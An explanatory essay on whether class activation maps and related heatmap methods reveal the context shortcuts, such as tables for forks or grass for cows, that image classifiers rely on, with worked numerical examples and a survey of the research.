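# Whether class activation maps reveal the context shortcuts that image classifiers rely on

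## Classifiers, context and what counts as a shortcut

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "fork" or "cow". A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap over the photograph showing where the classifier finds evidence for one label. Researchers use these maps to check that a classifier responds to the right part of the picture. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "fork", but its heatmap for "fork" is brightest over the dining table and dim over the fork. A natural interpretation is that the classifier has learned to detect tables and returns "fork" when it detects one. This interpretation implies something about how the classifier would label other pictures, such as a fork in a drawer or a bare table, and it is an open question how far a heatmap of one picture can support it.

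The heatmap in this example is imaginary, but the dependence of "fork" on tables is real. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. Dining tables appear in 10% of COCO's images, but in 76% of the images that contain a fork. When they covered the table with a grey box and left the fork visible, the network's prediction for "fork" changed at least 40% of the time. The grey box alone does not explain this, because covering one object changed the prediction for another only 10% of the time on average.

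### What the network computes and what the labels leave out

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. If each image gets a single label, the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The network in the fork experiment could give an image several labels, so it made a separate yes-or-no decision for each class.

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Such a network slides small filters over the image, then slides more filters over the results, for many layers. Each filter belongs to a unit that responds to some visual pattern. The unit's responses form a grid called a feature map, with one value for each position in the image, and a high value means that the pattern is present around that position. The grids get coarser from layer to layer and the patterns more meaningful. Zhou, Khosla and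 colleagues introduced CAMs in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), using networks that ended in 1,024 feature maps of about 14 by 14 positions each. Some of the last units responded to dog faces or fur, and others to sofas, tables or fireplaces.

Many networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average, and compute each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Averaging discards information about where features appear in the image. A CAM retains this information by applying the same weights to the feature maps themselves.

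During training, the network receives labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right class scores higher. A label such as "fork" applies to the whole photograph. It doesn't identify which pixels show the fork, or even indicate that a fork is a distinct object that fills only some of them. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, describe each photograph as a bag of patches with a single label, which is positive if at least one patch shows the object. The training data don't record which patches do.

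Their example is a duck on a pond. The patches of a duck photograph may show the duck's head, its feet, the water or the sky. Duck photographs show water more often than they show feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for the label than a patch with feet in it:

$$p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water}) > p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet}).$$

One way to cut a duck out of a picture is to score each patch by how probable it makes the label "duck" and keep the patches above some threshold. If water predicts the label better than feet do, any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. Choe and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some background cue predicts the label better than some part of the object does, even when the scores are the exact probabilities. More training images of the same kind would therefore not help. They suggest using different images: ducks with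 visible feet, and water without ducks. The proof also implies that a heatmap with bright water is not necessarily defective, because water is evidence for "duck" given those labels.

The labels do constrain the network indirectly, because context varies from image to image. About a quarter of the fork images in COCO have no dining table, and a network that detected only tables would get those wrong. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested how much classifiers learn about the object itself from such training. He took five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, and applied the final layer separately to each position of the last grid, which gave every position its own class. In about 94% of images, at least one position on the target object received the correct class, though this is a lenient test because a single position is enough.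 When he covered the object, at least one background position still received the correct class in 25% to 38% of images, depending on the network. Images with a covered object look unnatural, and Karjauv warns against reading such figures too exactly, but the results suggest that these classifiers have usually learned something about the object and quite often something about its surroundings too.

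### When a context cue is a shortcut

A context cue is anything in the image, other than the target object, that helps to predict the object's label. It can be a background, like the water behind the duck, or an object that often appears with the target, like the dining table with the fork. Using context is not a fault in itself. In satellite images of a disaster area, neighbouring buildings tend to have similar damage, so a classifier that uses the whole street will do well on most houses. According to *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026), such context helps on average but hurts on exceptions, such as the one house left standing on a destroyed street.

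*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the word "shortcut" for the harmful cases. Its best-known example, taken from a 2018 paper by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, is a network that recognises cows well on grassland but fails on cows at the beach. Most of the cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so detecting grass was a good way to get the label "cow" right. A network may also make the opposite error and identify an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

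Ordinary testing does not catch a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows, because accuracy is usually measured on a random part of the same image collection, where the cows also stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort the rules a network might learn by which images they work on. Some rules work only on the training images. Others, called shortcuts, also work on new images from the same source but fail when the source changes. A smaller group keeps working even then, and it should include the rule that people intended the network to learn.

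To show the gap, they trained a simple network in a small experiment to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. It learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the arrangement changed. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, and they concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

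The same cue can be a shortcut in one task and proper evidence in another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines shortcuts relative to the task. Whoever sets the task decides which features of the image are relevant to it. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey's running example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The lake behind a bird is a shortcut if the task is to judge the bird by its appearance, but if the task is to judge the habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird's plumage is the spurious feature.

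The dining table is a similar case. It is about the best evidence there could be for the scene label "dining room", so a classifier should use it. The units for sofas, tables and fireplaces that Zhou and colleagues found to matter for "living room" are also legitimate evidence. But for the object label "fork", the table is a shortcut, because tables can appear without forks and forks without tables. A heatmap that is bright over the table could look identical in the two cases, so someone who knows what the label is supposed to mean has to judge whether something has gone wrong.

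Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of definition. The first is based on generalisation, in the manner of Geirhos and colleagues. The second is causal and counts any feature whose link to the label is non-causal. The third equates shortcuts with features an adversary can easily disturb. These differences matter little for context cues. For example, the first two definitions both count grass as a shortcut for recognising cows, because grass does not make an animal a cow and a classifier that relies on it fails when the cow is on a beach. Their common ground is enough for a working definition of a shortcut as a cue that predicts the label in the training data, is not part of the intended task, and fails when conditions change.

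*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that background bias of the cow-and-pasture kind persists even in large models trained on images and text together, and concludes that scale alone will not remove it. One such model is CLIP, which matches images to captions. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over all test images with the same type of background. For railway track backgrounds, the top classes were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car".

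### Correlation, highlighting and reliance

A classifier relies on a cue if its prediction changes when the cue changes and everything else stays fixed. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write this as a difference of class scores. Let $x$ be the image, $c$ the class the network predicts for it, $z_c$ the score of that class, and $x^{\setminus q}$ the same image with the cue $q$ removed. Then

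$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

and a positive value means that the network relies on $q$ for this prediction. The label itself need not change. If removing the table lowers the score for "fork" from 9 to 6 and the next class stands at 4, the answer is still "fork", with less behind it. Plumb and colleagues count changed answers instead, which misses such cases but gives one easily understood percentage for each pair of objects. Both measures depend on a clean removal. A grey box large enough to hide a person hides a good deal else.

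Preferring a cue is different from relying on it. Geirhos and other colleagues had earlier shown networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks mostly classified these pictures by texture, and the 2020 paper on shortcuts uses that result as evidence. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that networks may favor a cue because it is more conspicuous, and that in these pictures the texture also covered the background. They instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. This criticism doesn't undermine the example of the cow on the beach, but it shows how much a finding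 about what a network uses can depend on the test.

People easily confuse three claims about the fork and the table. The first is that tables are correlated with the label "fork" in the data, which anyone can check by counting labels, without a network. The second is that the map for "fork" highlights the table, and checking this requires a network, an image and a threshold for what counts as bright. The third is that the prediction "fork" depends on the table, and checking this requires changing the table.

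Image classifiers don't always rely on correlations in their training data, and they sometimes rely on objects that are uncorrelated with the label. Plumb and colleagues took 13 pairs of COCO objects and built training sets in which the two objects were more and more strongly correlated. For 5 of the pairs, the networks lost little or no accuracy on balanced test images, where the second object carried no information about the first, so they had mostly not relied on the correlation. This was true even when the two objects had almost always appeared together in training. In the full collection, people appear in 54% of the images with a toothbrush and in 54% of all images, so a person is no clue to a toothbrush. Yet hiding the person changed the network's answer on "toothbrush" at least 40% of the time.

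Correlation can also mislead when it exists only in the images used for the check. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to treat a microscope lens in the picture as a sign of melanoma. The classifier was then examined on pictures in which a timestamp tended to appear with the lens. It could not have learned the timestamp as a shortcut, because no training image contained one, but anyone relying on correlation in those pictures would have had reason to suspect it.

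A CAM highlights regions of an image, but its readers usually want to know whether the classifier relies on those regions, and the language used to describe the maps encourages them to think it does. Zhou and colleagues define a CAM as showing the regions "used by the CNN" (convolutional neural network) to identify a category. They have a reason for this wording, since the map's values add up to the class score. But the map comes from processing a single image once, and establishing reliance requires comparing the classifier's output for that image with its output for an altered one.

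The values at a position can also depend on distant parts of the image. Karjauv tested Swin and MaxViT, two networks that exchange information widely across the image, and found that at least one background position received the target's class in about 90% of images. This fell to between 36% and 38% when the object was covered, so much of the apparent evidence in the background had come from the object.

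A heatmap can also hide a shortcut. Plumb and colleagues tested a network on a photograph of a person with a tennis racket. When they removed the person, the network no longer detected the racket, and when they removed only the racket, the network still detected one. Yet from their heatmap of the original photograph, a viewer could conclude that the network does not use the person to detect the racket. The heatmap comes from a method other than class activation mapping, one that traces the score back to individual pixels.

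## How a class activation map is computed and what its numbers mean

The values of a class activation map add up to the class score, so anyone with access to the network can calculate how much of the "fork" score comes from the part of the grid where the table is. But the network predicts the class with the highest score, so a region that supplies most of one class's score may have no influence on the prediction.

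### From feature maps to a score, and back to a map

Zhou and colleagues write $f_k(x,y)$ for the response of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$ of the last grid. They write the pooled value of a feature map as a sum, $F_k=\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$, which differs from the average only by a constant factor, the number of positions. The final layer has one weight $w_k^c$ for each pair of a unit $k$ and a class $c$, and the class score is

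$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F_k.$$

When a unit responds, it raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. Most final layers also add a constant, called the bias, to each score. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

Inserting the definition of $F_k$ turns the score into a double sum of products $w_k^c f_k(x,y)$, taken first over the positions and then over the units. Swapping the two sums means adding up all the units at one position first, and the result for each position is the class activation map:

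$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y),\qquad S_c=\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y).$$

The network computes the class score by adding up contributions from each unit, and the map shows the same contributions broken down by position. Both give the same total because only addition and multiplication by fixed weights lie between the last feature maps and the score. If another layer in between set negative totals to zero, for example, the two totals would no longer be equal.

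Only the weights differ between classes, so one run of the network produces a map for every class. Zhou and colleagues show this with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

For a small example, imagine a network with two units and a grid of only 2 by 2 positions. One unit responds to cutlery and the other to tabletops. Given a photograph of a fork at the top left of a table, their feature maps are

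$$f_{\text{cutlery}}=\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad f_{\text{tabletop}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\2&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Suppose the class "fork" has weight 1 for the cutlery unit and weight 2 for the tabletop unit. Then

$$M_{\text{fork}}=1\cdot\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}+2\cdot\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\2&2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}3&2\\4&4\end{bmatrix}.$$

The score for "fork" is 13, of which the tabletop unit contributes 10 and the cutlery unit 3. The map is brightest where the image shows only the table.

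### From the grid to a picture

The familiar heatmap is the grid enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it in colour. Enlarging the grid produces smooth contours but adds no information. The five ImageNet classifiers that Karjauv tested all take images of 224 by 224 pixels and end in a grid of 7 by 7, so each value stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. If a fork is narrower than a block, the values for the fork also include parts of the table underneath.

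Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers of their networks to get finer maps, with grids of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects. With a 14 by 14 grid, the classifier GoogLeNet failed to locate the object among its top five guesses in 43% of images, compared with 49% for the original version with a 7 by 7 grid. They think the coarser grid caused the higher error rate.

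Drawing a box requires deciding where the bright part ends. Zhou and colleagues kept every point above 20% of the map's maximum and drew the box around the largest connected area. They chose this threshold for locating objects, and it can mislead someone who wants to know where the score comes from. In the example above, the maximum is 4, so the threshold is 0.8 and the whole picture counts as highlighted. With a threshold of 80%, only the two lower positions remain, and both show table.

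A threshold can hide context as well. Suppose that on a 7 by 7 grid the fork covers two positions with a value of 8 each, and the table covers forty positions with a value of 0.5 each. The table supplies 20 of the 36 points, but the highlighted region contains only the fork, because 0.5 is below the threshold of 1.6 (20% of the maximum). Because the threshold is relative to the maximum, even a map whose values are all tiny has a highlighted region, as long as one value is positive.

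### Why a dominant region may decide nothing

Now add a second class to the 2 by 2 example. "Spoon" has weight 0.5 for the cutlery unit, because this unit responds better to forks, and weight 2 for the tabletop unit, because spoons lie on tables as often as forks do. Its map is

$$M_{\text{spoon}}=\begin{bmatrix}1.5&2\\4&4\end{bmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{fork}}-M_{\text{spoon}}=\begin{bmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

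The score is 13 for "fork" and 11.5 for "spoon", and the whole difference comes from the position that contains the fork. The tabletop adds ten to both scores, so it dominates the map for "fork" but doesn't affect which of the two classes scores higher.

This follows from the way classifiers with one label per image turn scores into probabilities. They use the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores:

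$$p_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_c}{p_d}=e^{S_c-S_d}.$$

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If "fork" and "spoon" are the only classes, a lead of 1.5 points gives "fork" a probability of 82%. If the tabletop unit stopped responding and the cutlery unit's response stayed the same, the scores would drop to 3 for "fork" and 1.5 for "spoon", and the probability of "fork" would still be 82%.

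The table does matter against other rivals. Let "cat" have weight 0 for both units and therefore a score of 0. With the table, "fork" leads "cat" by 13 points, and without it by 3. The probability of "cat" rises from practically nothing to about 4%. So the question of whether the table contributes to the prediction "fork" has no single answer until someone names the alternative. In general, the lead of class $c$ over class $d$ is

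$$S_c-S_d=\sum_{x,y}\sum_k\left(w_k^c-w_k^d\right)f_k(x,y),$$

and a unit with equal weights for the two classes drops out, however strongly it responds.

The argument applies only where classes compete. In a network that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, like that of Plumb and colleagues, each decision depends on that class's own score. Suppose the "fork" detector has a bias of −5 and its output is yes whenever the total is positive. If the total is 8 with the table and −2 without it, removing the table changes the output from yes to no. For such a network, the map of a single class, together with the bias, is the right one to examine.

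Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, generalise the point about softmax into an objection to explanations based on a single class score. Adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can arbitrarily change the individual scores and any explanation built on one of them. They conclude that a score is "meaningless" on its own, and they count Grad-CAM, the best-known generalisation of CAM, among the methods that depend on single scores.

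The 2 by 2 example shows how drastic this can be. Subtract 2 from the tabletop weight of every class, "cat" included. The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every possible image. Yet the map for "fork" is now

$$\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},$$

with no trace of the table. Two classifiers that behave identically can thus have a map that suggests a shortcut and a map that suggests none.

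Training does not determine which of the two versions a network ends up with. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that softmax removes any amount common to all scores, so training does not push the network to link that amount to features of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore find it puzzling that explanations based on single scores usually look sensible. They hypothesize that a class score also reflects how typical the image is of its class, which the network never had to learn. They support this with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images, so that the scores matched the distribution of real images more or less closely. Explanations were clearer when the match was closer and worse when it was looser. Their experiments concern maps over individual pixels, so extending the hypothesis to CAMs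 is a guess, but it would fit the fork example, because a table is typical of fork pictures whether or not it helps to tell forks from spoons.

### Maps that contrast classes

The obvious remedy is to map a difference between scores. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) put this as a change of question, from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?", and adapted Grad-CAM to the new question. A more recent method, by Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, works directly on the weights. If $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for the target class $c$, and $d$ is a similar class, the new weight is

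$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. At $\gamma=0$ the result is the ordinary map, and at $\gamma=1$ it is the full difference on which softmax depends. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default and average over the three most similar classes. In the fork example, a comparison with "spoon" at 0.6 gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}2.1&0.8\\1.6&1.6\end{bmatrix}.$$

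The fork is now the brightest spot, but the table still accounts for 4 of the 6.1 points, so the default setting removes only part of what the two classes share.

Their main example is a pair of blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mostly in the colour of their wings. The ordinary maps for the two classes are nearly identical and cover the body, while the contrast map highlights the wings. To measure the effect, they hid the 5% of pixels that were brightest in each map and recorded how much more the probability of the target class fell than that of its closest rival. On 525 bird species, this difference was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for the contrast version. The improvement is modest, and it barely showed up in a standard test that measures only the target class.

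Subtracting two finished heatmaps does not give the same result, because most software sets negative values to zero before it displays a map. Suppose a position has the value −1 for "fork" and −3 for "spoon". It favours "fork" by 2 points, but both finished maps show zero there, and so does their difference. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting the maps directly gave noisy results, while subtracting the weights first gave clean ones.

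Contrast maps can hide context shortcuts. In a *Finer-CAM* photograph of a bird on a beach, the ordinary map highlights some of the beach, and the contrast with birds from similar places removes that highlighting. Zhang and colleagues treat this as noise suppression, but the classifier may well use the beach to rule out forest birds, and a comparison with only beach birds cannot reveal that. In the fork example, the contrast with "spoon" removes the table, while the contrast with "cat" leaves the original map unchanged.

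It is possible to avoid choosing a rival by explaining the probability instead of the score. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirms that this yields a weighted contrast with the other classes. For a pooled network, differentiating the softmax gives each unit a weight proportional to

$$w_k^c-\sum_j p_j\,w_k^j,$$

which is its weight for the target class minus its average weight over all classes, with likely classes counting most. In the fork example the tabletop's weight becomes practically zero, because "spoon" is the only serious rival. A drawback is that all the weights shrink towards zero as the network approaches certainty.

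### Maps built from probabilities

Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, begin from a related complaint, that nobody can compare finished heatmaps across classes. Software usually rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. After this step the fork example looks as follows:

$$\text{fork: }\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \text{spoon: }\begin{bmatrix}0&0.2\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

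The top right position contributed 2 points to each class, but it now seems to matter a little for "spoon" and not at all for "fork".

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how much the highlighted regions of a network's two most likely classes overlap, using the 20% threshold. For ordinary CAMs from a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the shared area averaged 84% of the combined area on ImageNet and 76% on a set of 200 bird species, so most of what a map highlights for the top class is also highlighted for the runner-up. On a two-class medical task, telling the blood cells of leukaemia patients from normal ones, the overlap was 0.1%. They suspect that classifiers with few classes tend to discard whatever does not discriminate. The way training adjusts the weights supports this. With two classes, every correction that raises the weights of one class lowers those of the other by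 the same amount, so each map tends towards the negative of the other, and an ordinary map is already close to a contrast map.

Their own method is meant to produce maps whose values are shares of a probability. Applying softmax at each position and averaging the results doesn't achieve this, because the average of the local probabilities is not the probability the network outputs. For example, with two positions and two classes, the first class might lead by 4 points at one position and tie at the other. Its local probabilities are then 98% and 50%, which average 74%. The network averages the scores before applying softmax, so the first class leads by 2 points and gets a probability of 88%.

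Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that nobody can split the original probability exactly among positions, so they change the classifier. Their method, CAPE, computes a probability for each class at each position and weights each position by how strongly it responds over all classes. Its prediction is the weighted sum of these probabilities. The values in a CAPE map therefore add up to the class probability and can be compared across classes. For one photograph of a Siberian husky, CAPE gave "husky" 12.8% and "malamute" 10.9%, and a difference map shows which positions account for the 1.9-point gap. The overlap between the top two classes on ImageNet fell to 11% when they fitted CAPE to an already trained network.

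With CAPE, accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 76.1% to 74.4%, and its predictions differ from those of the original classifier often enough that Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using it to explain the original. Someone who used CAPE to check whether a deployed classifier relies on tables would therefore be examining a similar classifier instead of the deployed one.

### Grad-CAM, for networks without pooling

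CAM requires a network that pools its last feature maps and then applies a single layer of weights. Many older networks have several layers after the last grid, and Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain theirs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to leave the network as it is. They replace the class weights with gradients. A gradient measures how much the class score would change, per unit of change, if one value in a feature map changed slightly. The method has four steps:

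1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to every value in those maps.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over its $Z$ positions to get one weight per map: $\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: $L^c=\max\left(0,\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.

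Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from progressively earlier layers, whose units respond to small local patterns, located objects less and less well. Even with the last layer, the method failed to highlight some very thin bicycles in one photograph. The researchers suggest that a 14 by 14 grid may be too coarse to capture such shapes.

For a network that pools and then applies one layer of weights, the gradient is $w_k^c$ times a constant at every position of a feature map, so averaging it changes nothing. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, apart from the removal of negative values and a constant factor that disappears when the software rescales the map. This holds for most modern convolutional networks, including the ResNet family. In networks with more layers after the grid, the gradients describe only the effect of small changes around the current image, and the values of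 the map no longer add up to the score.

Setting negative values to zero also means that the map's values no longer add up to the class score, even in a pooled network. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only the regions that raise the class score, and they expected negative regions to belong to other objects in the picture. The step helps locate objects. Without it, the share of images in which the method failed to locate the object rose from 60% to 75%. But it also removes the evidence against the class, which is needed to explain the score. If a keyboard in the picture lowers the score for "fork", the finished map looks the same as if the network had ignored the keyboard. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a separate map, made by reversing the sign of the gradients, that highlights the regions that count against a class.

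### What averaging the gradients loses

The averaging in step 3 causes trouble in networks that skip pooling and give each position its own weight. Suppose the tabletop unit from the example feeds into such a network, with weights for "fork" that depend on the position:

$$f=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\2&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\3&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The lower left position adds 6 points to the score and the lower right subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number:

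$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0.5\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The two lower positions now look equally important, although one of them counts against the class. The upper right position is also highlighted, although its weight is zero.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a simple repair. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each value of a feature map by its own gradient:

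$$M_c^{\text{HiRes}}=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. In the example this gives 6 and −2 in the lower row and zeros above, which is exactly what the positions contribute. Draelos and Carin prove that the result matches the computation of the score in any convolutional network that has one layer of weights after its last grid, with or without pooling. With pooling, the new map is the same as CAM. For networks with several layers after the grid they offer no guarantee, and they knew of no gradient method that had one.

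To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, researchers trained two networks without pooling on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of objects. They then showed online workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method made which map. For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

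Both maps came from the same network, so Grad-CAM's better focus was an artefact that made the network look better than it was. In one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the image had contributed. Grad-CAM can also make a network look worse. On chest scans, it suggested that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Grad-CAM can therefore hide a context cue or show one that the network didn't use, at least in networks of this type. Draelos and Carin note that HiResCAM also takes little enough computation to use during training, where researchers can penalise a network for highlighting the wrong region.

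HiResCAM also has the problem with softmax. It accounts exactly for the score of one class, but a region can contribute most of that score without raising it relative to the scores of other classes.

### A pooled classifier as an average of local predictions

Karjauv reads the same formula in another way. Instead of fixing a class and looking at all positions, he fixes a position and looks at all classes. Let $h_{u,v}$ be the list of all units' responses at position $(u,v)$. Applying the final layer to this list alone gives a full set of class scores for that position, and the scores for the image are their average over the $N$ positions:

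$$z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\left(\Theta^{\top}h_{u,v}+b\right).$$

Here $\Theta$ contains the class weights and $b$ contains the biases, which Karjauv keeps. For each class, the values in the brackets are the class's CAM plus a constant. In this reading, a pooled classifier makes a prediction at every position and averages the scores.

The local predictions compare classes with each other, so adding the same amount to every class's score does not change them. In the fork example, "fork" wins the top left position by 3 to 1.5 and ties with "spoon" at the other three, once at 2 to 2 and twice at 4 to 4. These ties correctly show that the table does not help to choose between the two. However, ImageNet classifiers have no class for "nothing in particular", so a patch of bare wall must receive one of the 1,000 labels. Karjauv tried to filter out such predictions by their confidence, but this also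 removed correct predictions on the objects.

One experiment tested whether networks learn local predictions from labels for whole images. Each generated picture contained three to five geometric figures, but its label named only one of them. The network's image-level answer was right about 26% of the time, the best possible without knowing which figure the label referred to. Yet a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, named a figure that was really there at 94% of the positions covered by figures.

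Averaging also favours whatever covers a large area. Weak evidence at forty positions can outweigh strong evidence at two, and a tabletop usually takes up more room than a fork. Karjauv found signs of this effect on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. A ResNet-50 labelled 7% of these images correctly, but in 39% of them at least one position received the correct class, although with 49 positions some of those matches will be due to chance. He suggests that averaging also affects training, because it spreads the credit for a correct label over both the object and its surroundings.

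### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. If the network averages its final tokens and applies one layer of weights, the CAM formula stays the same, with tokens in place of positions. The map's values still add up to the class score, apart from the bias. A common version with patches of 16 by 16 pixels has a grid of 14 by 14 tokens.

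A token is less closely tied to its patch than a convolutional unit is to its block of pixels, because self-attention lets tokens exchange information across the whole image in each layer. A bright token over the table may therefore carry evidence from the fork, as Karjauv's tests with covered objects indicate. Units in convolutional networks also respond to pixels outside their own block, but they draw mainly on nearby pixels.

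Many transformers classify an image from a single extra token, which belongs to no patch and collects information, instead of averaging their tokens. One can still apply the final layer to the patch tokens, and the result is often informative. For one such network, Karjauv found the correct class at 73% of the positions on the target object. But these values do not add up to anything the network computes, so a reader cannot use them to tell what share of the score came from the table.

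The sum also fails when a network has a more complicated final stage. Karjauv trained two versions of a ResNet-18, one with a single layer of weights after pooling and one with three. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 70.5% and 71.4%, but the share of positions on the object that received the correct class was 53% with one layer and 16% with three. He suspects that the larger final stage relies on combinations of features that exist only after pooling brings together cues from different parts of the image.

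## Counting which objects lie under the highlighted regions

A heatmap shows only how a classifier responded to one photograph. The map for "fork" may be bright over the table in one picture and over the fork in the next, and whoever chose the picture may have chosen it because the map was striking. Looking at more maps by eye helps, but slowly. If a classifier uses an odd cue in 5% of the images of a class, someone who looks at 20 maps from that class has a 36% chance of never seeing it, and could easily dismiss a single occurrence as a fluke. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of an image benchmark and missed a strange cue in the aeroplane pictures. They found it later by having a program sort the maps into groups.

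Instead of inspecting maps by eye, researchers can use a program to count how often tables, forks or walls lie under the highlighted region. This requires a map for every image of a class and a record of where each object is. The counts describe the classifier's behaviour on a whole set of images and, unlike many other tests for context, identify specific objects. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) compares how well networks classify whole agricultural photographs with how well they classify patches that show mostly background. On several of the eight datasets, the networks could still predict the label from the background patches, but the comparison did not reveal what in the background they had used.

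### Dining rooms and bathrooms

Zhou and colleagues made such a count in the paper that introduced CAMs. They took 4,675 images from SUN, a collection of scene photographs. The images covered ten scene categories, each with at least 200 images in which annotators had outlined and named the objects. They ran the images through their modified GoogLeNet, already trained on ImageNet, and fed its pooled features to ten linear classifiers, each of which separates one scene from the others. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, just as a network's final layer does, so its weights can take the place of the class weights in the CAM formula.

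For two of the ten scenes, they published the six objects that appear most often in the images and the six that most often overlap the strongly highlighted regions:

| Dining room: most frequent | Dining room: most often highlighted | Bathroom: most frequent | Bathroom: most often highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall 0.99 | table 0.96 | wall 1.00 | sink 0.84 |
| chair 0.98 | chair 0.85 | floor 0.85 | faucet 0.80 |
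| floor 0.98 | chandelier 0.80 | sink 0.77 | countertop 0.80 |
| table 0.98 | plate 0.73 | faucet 0.74 | toilet 0.72 |
| ceiling 0.75 | vase 0.69 | mirror 0.62 | bathtub 0.70 |
| window 0.73 | flowers 0.63 | bathtub 0.56 | towel 0.54 |

The objects most often highlighted in dining rooms include chandeliers, plates, vases and flowers, none of which appears in more dining rooms than windows do. They don't include walls or floors, which appear in nearly every dining room. For bathrooms, the list of most highlighted objects has the countertop, toilet and towel where the list of most common objects has the wall, floor and mirror. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the highlighted regions often correspond to objects that are indicative of the scene. The lists support this, because walls would have come first in both rooms if the maps had highlighted objects according to how common they are.

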